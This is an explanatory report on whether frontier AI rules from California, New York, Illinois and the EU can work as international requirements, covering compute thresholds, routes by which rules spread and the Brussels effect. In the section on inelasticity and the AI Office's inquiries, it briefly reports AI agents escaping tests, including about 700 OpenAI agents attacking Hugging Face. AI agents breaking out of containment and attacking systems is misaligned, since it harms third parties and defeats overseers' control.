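# Whether frontier AI rules made in one country can serve as international requirements

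## What it means for a national AI rule to become an international requirement

Most rules for the most capable AI models come from the United States, above all California, and the European Union. Legislators elsewhere have begun to copy them, companies follow some of them in countries that never passed them, and the US government applies some of its own to data centres abroad. Whether such a rule can serve as an international requirement depends on what it is expected to do outside its home country. "Home country" here means the country that first made the rule and whose courts and agencies its drafters had in mind.

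### The models and the companies that make them

General-purpose AI is software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that frontier AI is a subset of general-purpose AI, not a separate technology, so a model can be general-purpose without being near the frontier. Because the frontier moves, legislators need a way to specify which models their rules cover.

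Frontier AI rules usually apply above a compute threshold, an amount of training computation counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). California's statute, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), according to the archive copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Under the EU's AI Act, models above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, are presumed to fall under the Act's strictest duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, reported three known models above California's threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. Both counts are probably too low because they rest on outside estimates. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest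 models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

A compute threshold lets a company work out before training starts whether a law will cover it. But compute is a proxy for danger, and a more efficient training method can produce a dangerous capability with less compute than the threshold. For that reason, the EU's AI Office can also designate models below the threshold directly. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose writing group works mainly in Chinese institutions, defines frontier AI by capability instead of a fixed threshold. Its definition includes models that lead in one specialised field, as well as software agents and robots built on frontier models. The jurisdictions that might one day share a rule therefore do not yet agree on which systems it would cover.

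A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Some laws add a size test. In California, only a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, has to publish a safety plan. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, mainly because of money and chips. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies owned just over 5%. In the same year, Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom.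 "Notable" is a looser test than "frontier", so frontier models probably come from fewer places than this. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues estimate that both fall below California's compute threshold.

The risks extend beyond those two countries. A model gets its capabilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them. In an example from Schwab and colleagues, a developer's choices about training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce sexual images of children. If it can, people can produce them wherever the model is available. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider set of dangers, including cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and systems that escape human control, though they judged that the systems of 2025 were not yet capable enough to do this. They also put the number of weekly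 users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more.

Here, a middle power is a state or bloc of some economic weight that hosts no frontier developer. Its government has to deal with models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax", in the words of Schwab and colleagues. Many such governments also start with few systems of their own for overseeing AI. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Adopting an existing rule is an obvious way for these governments to avoid some of the work of developing their own.

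### The kinds of rule at issue

The least binding kind is the voluntary commitment, a public promise that is not itself enforceable in court. Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, as Digital Watch reported in *Leading tech companies commit to responsible development of AI* (2024), and the number later rose to twenty. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a newer example, the one-page White House accord of 29 September 2026, in which six American companies promised internal controls and outside audits. The signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

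Safety-framework laws turn one of these promises into a legal duty. A safety framework is a developer's written plan for assessing severe risks from its models and responding when those risks reach set levels. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, mostly voluntarily. California has required the largest developers to publish and follow one since 1 January 2026 (date from DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025), and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

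Under market-access law, a company that wants to offer its model in a territory has to meet that territory's legal requirements, wherever it trained the model. The EU AI Act is the main example.

An export control requires a licence to transfer listed goods, software or technology to certain places or people. The United States applies these controls to advanced AI chips and, since November 2026, to renting those chips' computing power from data centres in other countries.

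The last kind is the know-your-customer duty, which requires a company to establish who a customer is, and who owns or controls it, before supplying it. For a cloud provider, which rents out computing power, that means finding out who is behind an account. The American chip rules now include such checks, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have put know-your-customer duties on the operators of large computing clusters.

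### Three senses of "generalise"

People who claim that a rule generalises may be referring to its adoption, transferability or authority. Adoption means that other states enact the rule or that companies follow it abroad. Transferability means that the rule would have the same effects under another country's institutions. Authority means that people elsewhere have good reason to accept the rule as binding on them.

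In an invented example, the country of Arden requires frontier developers to report serious accidents to a safety office within fifteen days. The office's engineers read the reports and can order repairs.

- Belmar copies the law word for word, because Arden made that a condition of a trade deal. Belmar has no engineers to read the reports and had no say in the text. It has adopted a rule that does nothing there, and its people have little reason to respect it.
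- Corvia has an excellent safety office and courts that developers obey, so Arden's rule would work there from the first day. But Corvia's parliament has never taken it up, no company follows it there, and Corvia owes Arden's legislature no obedience. The rule is transferable and nothing more.
- Dovre sent delegates to a conference that used Arden's law as its draft. They argued over the text with an equal vote and agreed to be bound by it. Then Dovre's parliament let the bill lapse, companies ignored the rule, and no office exists that could handle a report. Dovre has good reason to regard the rule as binding, and has neither enacted it nor built anything that would make it work.

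Real disputes are messier than this, mainly because people offer evidence for one sense as if it settled another. CSIS found four measures in all nine sets of rules it examined: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks of each model, and reduce them. That is decent evidence of adoption, although six of the nine are American state bills (one vetoed, others still pending) and a seventh is a proposal by the developer Anthropic. But it gives almost no reason to think that a published framework would protect anyone in a country without the regulators and journalists to read it. On the question of authority, CSIS itself notes that voices from the Global South were conspicuously absent from the process.

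The three senses also require different kinds of proof. Anyone can check adoption by reading statutes and company policies. Checking transferability requires comparing results between countries, and few results exist so far. California's law has been in effect for less than a year, and the state's first public summary of incident reports is not due until 2027. Authority has to be argued, based on who took part in making a rule and whether participation is what makes a rule binding.

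### How a rule travels

The simplest route is for one legislature to copy another's law. Governor Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York, Illinois and California now share definitions, scope and core duties, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), and a draft bill in Congress would extend the same pattern to federal law. Legislatures also change what they copy. For example, Illinois added a mandatory independent audit, which California had considered and dropped. These states belong to one country, have similar courts and regulate the same companies, so they are an easy test of whether one jurisdiction can adopt another's rules.

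Companies can also carry a rule abroad by complying with it everywhere. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, much as companies did with the EU's data-protection law. When the rule is European, people call this the Brussels effect. Schwab and colleagues report an argument that it mostly won't happen with AI, because a company can sell the same trained model in every market and cheaply vary the paperwork, giving European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum. They also report the reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for these models apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market is expensive. If both points are right, companies will comply worldwide with duties that change the model, but will often produce the required documents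 only for the markets that demand them.

A government that controls something others need can attach conditions to its supply. The American rule of November 2026 puts obligations on companies outside the United States that hold the controlled chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and it required no vote in any foreign parliament. Governments can also cooperate, as the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, did that same month when they signed a declaration on AI supply chains and pledged to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Asked about the declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

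Technical standards are a less noticed way for rules to cross borders. A committee of experts agrees on how to test a model or manage a risk, and legislators refer to that standard instead of writing their own. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they work national and international standards into their safety frameworks. It also directs state officials to consider international standards when they recommend changes to the law's definitions. A committee in another country can therefore affect what a Californian company has to explain, even if California's legislature never votes on the standard.

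A treaty is slower than the other routes, but it is the only one that requires the formal consent of the states it binds. It has the most authority with those who took part in drafting it. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in negotiating its 2024 convention on AI. Five were Latin American and the rest were high-income countries; none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, have much less in place between them. Their officials discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents in September 2026, but it was not yet working by mid-November, VOA reported, citing Reuters.

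Matching rules do not prove that one jurisdiction copied another. CSIS doubts that Europe exported its model to the American states, or the other way round, and describes the rules as developing side by side. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a compute threshold that most of the state bills still use. EU negotiators were working on their own chapter at about the same time and took that threshold as a benchmark. Many of the same companies, researchers and campaign groups then advised both sides, which can also make laws resemble each other.

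### Four views and what divides them

Some people hold that frontier AI rules generalise because the models and their dangers are the same everywhere, so a rule that is sound in one country is sound in others. Others expect rules to spread through market power, whether or not they suit the places that adopt them. Sceptics argue that a rule depends on the institutions of the country where it developed and loses its effect without them. Still others argue that a rule for everyone must be negotiated in a process open to everyone, however good its content. These groups disagree mainly about which features of a rule are specific to its home country, whether company promises work abroad, whether countries can share controls on supply or can only submit to them, and whether the same text protects people equally in different places.

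## The view that the rules generalise because the models and dangers are the same everywhere

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a developer can run the same file for customers in Toronto and Nairobi. If that file can help someone build a biological weapon, it can do so in either city. People who think frontier AI rules generalise start from this fact.

Supporters of this view add that the worst harms cross borders. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a set of vetted organisations because it was so good at finding security holes. According to CSIS, the model reportedly found thousands of them in major operating systems. Hospitals and banks worldwide run those systems, so a careless release by one American company would have endangered people in countries that had no say in it.

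The same few companies also have to comply everywhere. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of companies covered by California's SB 53 at about five to eight. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, assumed that the Act's strictest duties would apply to five to fifteen companies.

On this view, a duty that makes a developer find and fix a danger is sound whichever legislature wrote it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk fits the argument well because none of the dangers it lists is specific to California. According to the copy in AGORA, the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level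 help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

Some of the people who write these rules also present them as suitable for use beyond one jurisdiction. The chairs of the EU safety chapter called it "a starting point for global standards" in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Anthropic offered its proposed rules to legislators for use at state, federal or international level.

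However, identical models and dangers don't by themselves show that every country needs the same duty. If California requires a developer to test whether its model helps people make biological weapons, and the developer does it properly, a user in Kenya is already safer, and a Kenyan copy of the statute might add very little. Because the models are identical, everyone has a reason to want the testing done once, by someone competent. Anyone who argues that every country needs the duty must also show that it fails in one place unless other places impose it too.

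### What happens when a company can move

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to a place with laxer rules while still serving customers in the stricter one. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, model it in three steps. First, a government regulates conduct on its own territory, where it has police, courts and staff. Second, each company decides whether to comply, leave the market or evade the rule by moving. Moving is risky for a car maker, because customs officers can seize its cars at the port, but cheap for a company that delivers its product over the internet. Third, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad.

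Google Books is their example of the second step. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law, and then showed extracts to readers in Europe without scanning any there. For the third step they use the American CLOUD Act of 2018. An appeals court had ruled that Microsoft did not have to give emails stored in Europe to the FBI, so Congress required American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever it is stored.

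A company trains an AI model once, in one place, and sells it everywhere. The EU AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Lancieri and colleagues consider it an open question whether that law covers training outside the EU. A developer therefore has some reason to train elsewhere.

Competition between governments makes this worse. A company can share its gains with a host country through jobs and exports, which gives the host a reason to keep its rules lax. Lancieri and colleagues say Ireland has done this inside the EU with low taxes and light regulation. They see four possible outcomes, depending on how far governments' preferences differ and how much companies lose by making separate versions for different places. Different local rules may coexist, as they do in consumer protection. Governments may agree to harmonise their rules. Companies may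 adopt one strict standard worldwide, as Apple did when it put USB-C sockets on all new iPhones after an EU mandate. Finally, each country may insist on its own rules and accept worse or more expensive products.

For people who think the dangers are the same everywhere, harmonisation is the obvious answer, because companies could not escape the rules by moving to another country. Lancieri and colleagues' model gives a reason to want a common rule, but they doubt that governments will agree on one. They predict fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, since governments see AI as a matter of national power. In their view, broad harmonisation would need something like an international consensus that AI threatens humanity and calls for safeguards similar to those on nuclear weapons.

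It also suggests that regulatory arbitrage is a smaller problem than it first appears. Lancieri and colleagues note that evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond. Legislators can also write a rule so that moving doesn't help. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a developer that trains in another country and sells in New York still has to comply. It can avoid the law only by giving up its New York customers, which would be a large loss, although Apple and Meta have both withheld AI models from Europe.

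The remaining danger doesn't depend on customers. A company could train a model in a country without rules and use it only internally, or thieves could steal the weights before release. A law that applies only when a company offers its model locally would cover neither case, even though a resulting cyberattack or epidemic could still reach the country that passed the law. The case for the same duty in several countries is strongest here, but it applies only to the few places with enough chips to train a frontier model.

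### What nine sets of rules have in common

If the dangers are the same, one might expect legislators in different places to impose similar duties. Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta tested something close to this in the CSIS comparison, which runs to June 2026. Six of its nine texts are state laws or bills: California's SB 53 and vetoed SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, Michigan's H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630. The other three are the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework.

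All nine texts call for developers to assess and reduce risks, and to publish a safety framework and update it regularly, although developers may publish only a summary or a redacted version. Every text except Anthropic's also calls for security against theft or tampering, and every text except the RAISE Act and the Seoul commitments protects whistleblowers.

The laws and bills differ in whom they cover, which models and risks they cover, and how severe an outcome has to be. The table compares the three enacted state laws with the EU regime and with two bills that took a different approach. The state figures come from the statutory texts, including the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in the version the state Senate passed. The EU compute threshold comes from the European Commission's *Article 51*, and the list of risks that European developers must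 always assess comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSIS is the only source for SB 1047, the Michigan bill and the EU's definition of a serious incident.

| | California, New York, Illinois | EU AI Act and code | SB 1047 (vetoed) and Michigan (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers; in Illinois, CSIS adds auditors | Developers, with light duties for companies that fine-tune a model | SB 1047: developers, operators of computing clusters, auditors. Michigan: developers and auditors |
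| Which models | Above 10²⁶ operations; framework duties only if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Above 10²⁵ operations, plus any model the Commission designates | SB 1047: above 10²⁶ and $100 million in computing costs, or fine-tuned with 10²⁵ and $10 million. Michigan: $5 million on one model and $100 million on all models in a year |
| Which risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; loss of control | The same weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; other risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Weapons, serious crimes and cyberattacks |
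| How bad an outcome | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | A "serious incident", which can be one death, a serious cybersecurity breach, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to infrastructure, property or the environment | SB 1047: mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or grave harm to public safety |

CSIS's account needs a few corrections. The three American statutes set the threshold at more than 50 to 100 people killed or seriously injured, *or* more than $1 billion in damage. CSIS's summary joins the two conditions with "and" and leaves out injuries. Requiring both would exclude an engineered virus that killed thousands of people without damaging any property. The usual deadline for reporting incidents in Illinois is 72 hours in the Senate's text, as in New York, rather than the 15 days CSIS gives. Of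 the three states, only California allows 15 days. Under SB 53, a smaller developer above the compute threshold still has to publish a basic transparency report for each new model, although CSIS treats the revenue test as a limit on the whole law.

CSIS cites a lower EU threshold of 10²³ operations for basic duties such as technical documentation. That number comes from guidelines the Commission issued later, not from the Act itself, and models below it can still qualify, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

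A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is subject to Europe's strictest duties but to none under California's SB 53. Outside analysts also disagree about which developers SB 53 covers. Using outside estimates of training compute, CSIS counted only OpenAI and xAI, while Brookings also includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Europe's threshold may change too. The chairs of the EU safety chapter warned that hundreds of models might exceed it within a few years, far more than the handful they had in mind, and asked the Commission to use its power to change it.

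The nine texts set out similar procedures, which seems to support this view, but they differ on which dangers count. That is a problem because the view depends on the dangers being the same everywhere. The three enacted state laws and the EU code all cover mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and it is hard to think of a country where these would not be harms. But governments disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. How large a harm must be before the law steps in is also partly a political choice, since no fact about AI settles whether the threshold should be one death or fifty. The claim that the dangers are the same everywhere is therefore plausible for a short list of catastrophes but much weaker for other harms.

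### Whether the nine texts are separate cases

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a survey of marriage customs in several hundred societies and argued that certain customs occurred together too often to be chance. Francis Galton asked how many of those societies were independent of one another, since some might have copied a custom from a neighbour or inherited it from a common ancestor. Social scientists call this Galton's problem, and it also applies to laws.

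Agreement among national laws is stronger evidence for a measure when the legislatures decide independently. Suppose a useless measure has an even chance of getting into any given law. If nine legislatures decide separately, the chance that all nine adopt it is 1 in 512, so unanimous adoption would be good evidence that a measure isn't useless. But if eight of them copy the first, the chance is 1 in 2, and their agreement is no better evidence than a single law.

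The nine texts are much closer to the second case, because they all derive from company policy. California's legislature noted in SB 53's opening findings that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", and that not all of them reported consistently enough. The New York legislature made nearly the same finding in nearly the same words. The Seoul commitments came after the first company policies and before these laws, and CSIS thinks they probably grew out of weeks of negotiation with the companies.

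The state laws draw on one another. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, the original New York act applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing, and it set the harm threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured. New York later replaced that text with one whose definition of catastrophic risk matches California's word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the change as a move to align with California. The Illinois bill contains the same definition, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the Illinois act "modeled in significant part" on the other two.

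An earlier draft of California's SB 53 set the threshold at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. California lowered it to 50, New York followed, and Illinois also used 50. Nothing about weapons or software makes 50 the right number, so the three legislatures are unlikely to have chosen it independently.

The AI industry encouraged states to copy one another's laws. Illinois lawmakers sought a de facto national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists", according to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared template under the name "reverse federalism". OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the RAISE Act and told reporters that similar laws in two large states were good for policy overall, according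 to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Their support is understandable, since one set of rules costs less to follow than several. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the three state laws look like "an intentionally coordinated set".

The American and European rules are linked mostly through people involved in both. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, campaigned for SB 1047 and soon after its veto began chairing a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another working group and co-wrote the California report that preceded SB 53. CSIS adds that some of the campaign groups active on both sides of the Atlantic shared philanthropic funders. Lobbying alone may also explain any resemblance between the later laws and Anthropic's proposal, which CSIS chose over other companies' frameworks because Anthropic had published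 it during the state debates in order to influence them.

Company opposition also helped determine which measures became law. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and no later bill in the comparison kept that duty. Drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required independent evaluation, and an early RAISE Act would have banned the release of models that posed too high a risk. Legislators removed these provisions from the final versions. CSIS calls the most widely accepted measures the "minimum common denominator" among those involved. The four shared measures therefore partly reflect what developers were willing to accept.

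It may be fair to count the nine texts that agree as two partly independent cases, one American and one European, both drawing on the practice of the same companies. Their agreement is therefore much weaker support than the number of texts suggests.

### Why a shared origin does not make a rule wrong

Where a rule came from is weak evidence of whether it works. Surgeons learned to wash their hands from other surgeons, and hand-washing still prevents infections. Frontier AI rules may also share authors simply because few people understand the subject, and a legislature that avoided all of those people would probably have written a worse law. Companies know their own models best, so their policies were a reasonable place to start.

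Later legislators also revised the rules they copied. New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents, Illinois required an annual audit, and the drafters of the EU code made manipulation one of the risks that developers must always assess. All of them could have dropped the safety framework but kept it. This is only limited evidence in its favour, because large developers already had such frameworks and keeping the requirement therefore provoked little opposition.

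Because the frameworks share an origin, their agreement doesn't show that the idea behind them is right. Their early results don't show it either. According to CSIS, SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management, judged every company with a published framework to be weak or very weak, and gave the best of them 34%. This suggests that a developer can have a framework and still manage its risks badly, though it doesn't show that the idea is wrong.

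### What would count as independent confirmation

A government that independently adopted the same measures would help confirm this view. It would have to work from its own evidence, with different advisers and without lobbying from the American companies. China is the obvious candidate because it has its own frontier developers, although Chinese researchers read many of the same papers. Its agreement would be stronger evidence than a fourth American state law based on the same template.

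Agreement among legislatures would also be stronger evidence for this view if companies had opposed the rule. Legislators in New York and California dropped mandatory outside evaluation, while Illinois kept a version of it and Michigan's bill still includes one. If several legislatures with separate politics require it over the companies' objections, lobbying for a convenient common text will be a poor explanation for their agreement.

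The best evidence would be the rules' results, but these are hard to measure because the same models are used everywhere. If an Illinois audit leads a developer to fix its model, users in California and Kenya get the fix too, so researchers have no unaffected place to compare with Illinois. Comparing developers just above and just below a legal threshold would avoid this problem, but there are too few developers for a statistical comparison.

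The remaining option is to study individual cases closely. A persuasive case would be one where a developer found a dangerous capability only because its framework required the test, and then dealt with it before release. The public incident reports that California, New York and Illinois plan to publish from 2027, 2028 and 2029 respectively are unlikely to supply one. The incidents will be anonymised and combined, so outsiders will struggle to connect an incident with a particular company's framework. Illinois's audits are more promising. Under the Illinois General Assembly text, from 2028 an outside auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But the audits test compliance, so they could show that a developer follows its framework without showing that the framework prevents harm.

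## The view that rules spread through market power, whether or not they fit

A rule can spread without anyone checking whether it suits the places it reaches. If companies must follow a rule to sell in a large market, and find it cheaper to do the same thing everywhere, the rule also affects people in other countries. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the European version the Brussels effect, meaning "the EU's unilateral power to regulate global markets".

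People now use "Brussels effect" for several different things. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes EU law that applies directly to companies abroad, foreign legislatures that copy EU law, companies that extend an EU rule to their operations worldwide, and EU standards that are adopted in treaties or technical standards. Bradford mainly means companies extending EU rules worldwide, which scholars call the de facto effect. Copying by legislatures is the de jure effect. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, produced both. Apple and Google applied its standards worldwide, and it inspired laws in California and Brazil, according to Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (2025).

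### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford expects the effect where a jurisdiction has a large market, can enforce its rules, and prefers strict ones. Companies must also be unable to take their business elsewhere (she calls this inelasticity) or to split their products cheaply by market (non-divisibility).

The EU market has about 450 million consumers. According to The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*, OpenAI and Anthropic count on European revenue to help pay for training runs and data centres, but this gives Europe only a little leverage. A large market also helps only while companies are free to sell to it. In 2026 the US government blocked or delayed foreign access to both companies' newest models, and European customers had to wait for a decision from Washington.

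The EU has more legal power to enforce its AI rules than practical capacity to do so. Schwab and colleagues found eleven jurisdictions with a public body that has a mandate to evaluate AI models. Only the European Commission's AI Office can act on what an evaluation finds. But its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The unit also depends on developers for access to their models. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) describes a case in which that access was delayed.

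EU rules for frontier AI models are strict by international standards. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, which exclude the United States and China, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. But Crum notes that the AI Act is mostly about procedure and leaves much of the content open. A company that follows it worldwide will therefore apply the Act's procedures in other countries, but perhaps few firm limits on what a model may do.

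Inelasticity is harder to judge, because a developer can't move Europe's customers but can give them up, or build a model and never offer it to the public. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover even models that stay in-house. The Commission partly agrees. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (programs that act on their own) broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A Commission official later said that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model gets out and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, so a court may have to decide.

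Open models are a bigger gap. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and the developer may have no business in Europe that the Commission could fine. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, warns that Chinese open models are approaching the frontier with weaker safeguards and appear harder for Western regulators to reach.

That leaves non-divisibility, and here the answer depends on what exactly the EU requires.

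### What the EU requires of general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, document the results so that others can check them, and report serious incidents, according to Christoph's *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* (2026).

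The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the last, a developer writes a safety framework, evaluates each model before release, and sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains how it assessed the risks. It also reports incidents, with deadlines that depend on their severity. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it meets its duties under the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

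The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model.

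So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, on the advice of a panel of scientific experts, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico. In early November it sent the two companies more questions, about agents that had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that month that requests for information always come first and that investigations were possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), although Punto Informatico had already called the October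 inquiries an investigation.

Virkkunen also said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. That is a serious problem for a regime that relies on developers to report on themselves. Later that month, several campaign groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims and to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

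### Whether companies can keep compliance inside Europe

Schwab and colleagues report two writers' opposing views on divisibility, or whether companies can keep European compliance separate. Joel Christoph thinks they can, because the trained model stays the same and only the paperwork differs. He contrasts this with the GDPR, which made companies rebuild their systems for storing and processing data. Once they had done so, running a weaker system elsewhere would have saved them nothing. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself.

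The other writer, Iradukunda, argues that the Code's safety measures act on the model throughout and are therefore too costly to confine to Europe.

This table compares the two arguments one duty at a time. Its last column is a judgment about what is technically possible, not a record of what companies do.

| What the developer has to do | What it changes | Could the developer limit it to Europe? |
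|---|---|---|
| Write documentation and Model Reports | Paperwork | Yes, cheaply |
| Report incidents to the AI Office | What the regulator knows | Yes, although any repair may reach everyone |
| Test the model before release | What the developer knows about the model | No, if it sells the same model everywhere |
| Train the model to refuse dangerous requests | The model's weights | Only by maintaining a second version |
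| Filter requests, or restrict who gets access | The service around the model | Yes, by checking where the customer is |
| Protect the weights from theft | Wherever copies are stored | Not usefully, because a thief needs only one copy |

Christoph seems right about paperwork, and Iradukunda about testing, refusals and security. Filters and access controls are a problem for Iradukunda's view because they can do a lot to prevent misuse, and a developer can switch them on for some customers and off for others. If developers met a European rule mainly through these measures, it might change very little for a user in Brazil.

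Paperwork may still spread if it is useful enough. In his February essay, Christoph describes a compliance team choosing between a package made only for Europe and one that regulators elsewhere could also read. If the AI Office accepts free-form reports, the team may have to prepare five different packages. If it requires a common format that lists the model version, the testers' access and their methods, a regulator in Tokyo could reuse the European report. On this account, the effect depends on Europe making compliance easy to repeat, which is partly up to the AI Office.

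### Cases that might settle the dispute

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, studied 375 language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. Using US releases as the baseline, it found that companies delayed or withheld at least 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the United Kingdom, according to tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om*. Meta had the highest rate in the EU, at 26%. Anthropic's web app for Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days late. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases of delay or non-release. Data protection was the chief regulatory obstacle, as Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) also reported.

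These numbers show that companies can and do treat Europe separately. When a rule gets in the way, some delay the European release instead of changing the product for everyone. But the study provides little evidence about the Code of Practice. The period it covers ended before the Commission could fine anyone under the AI Act's rules for these models, and it reports no visible effect from the Act itself yet. Because the study compares release dates, it would also record no delay if a company changed its model to satisfy the EU and released it everywhere on the same day, even though this would be the Brussels effect at its strongest.

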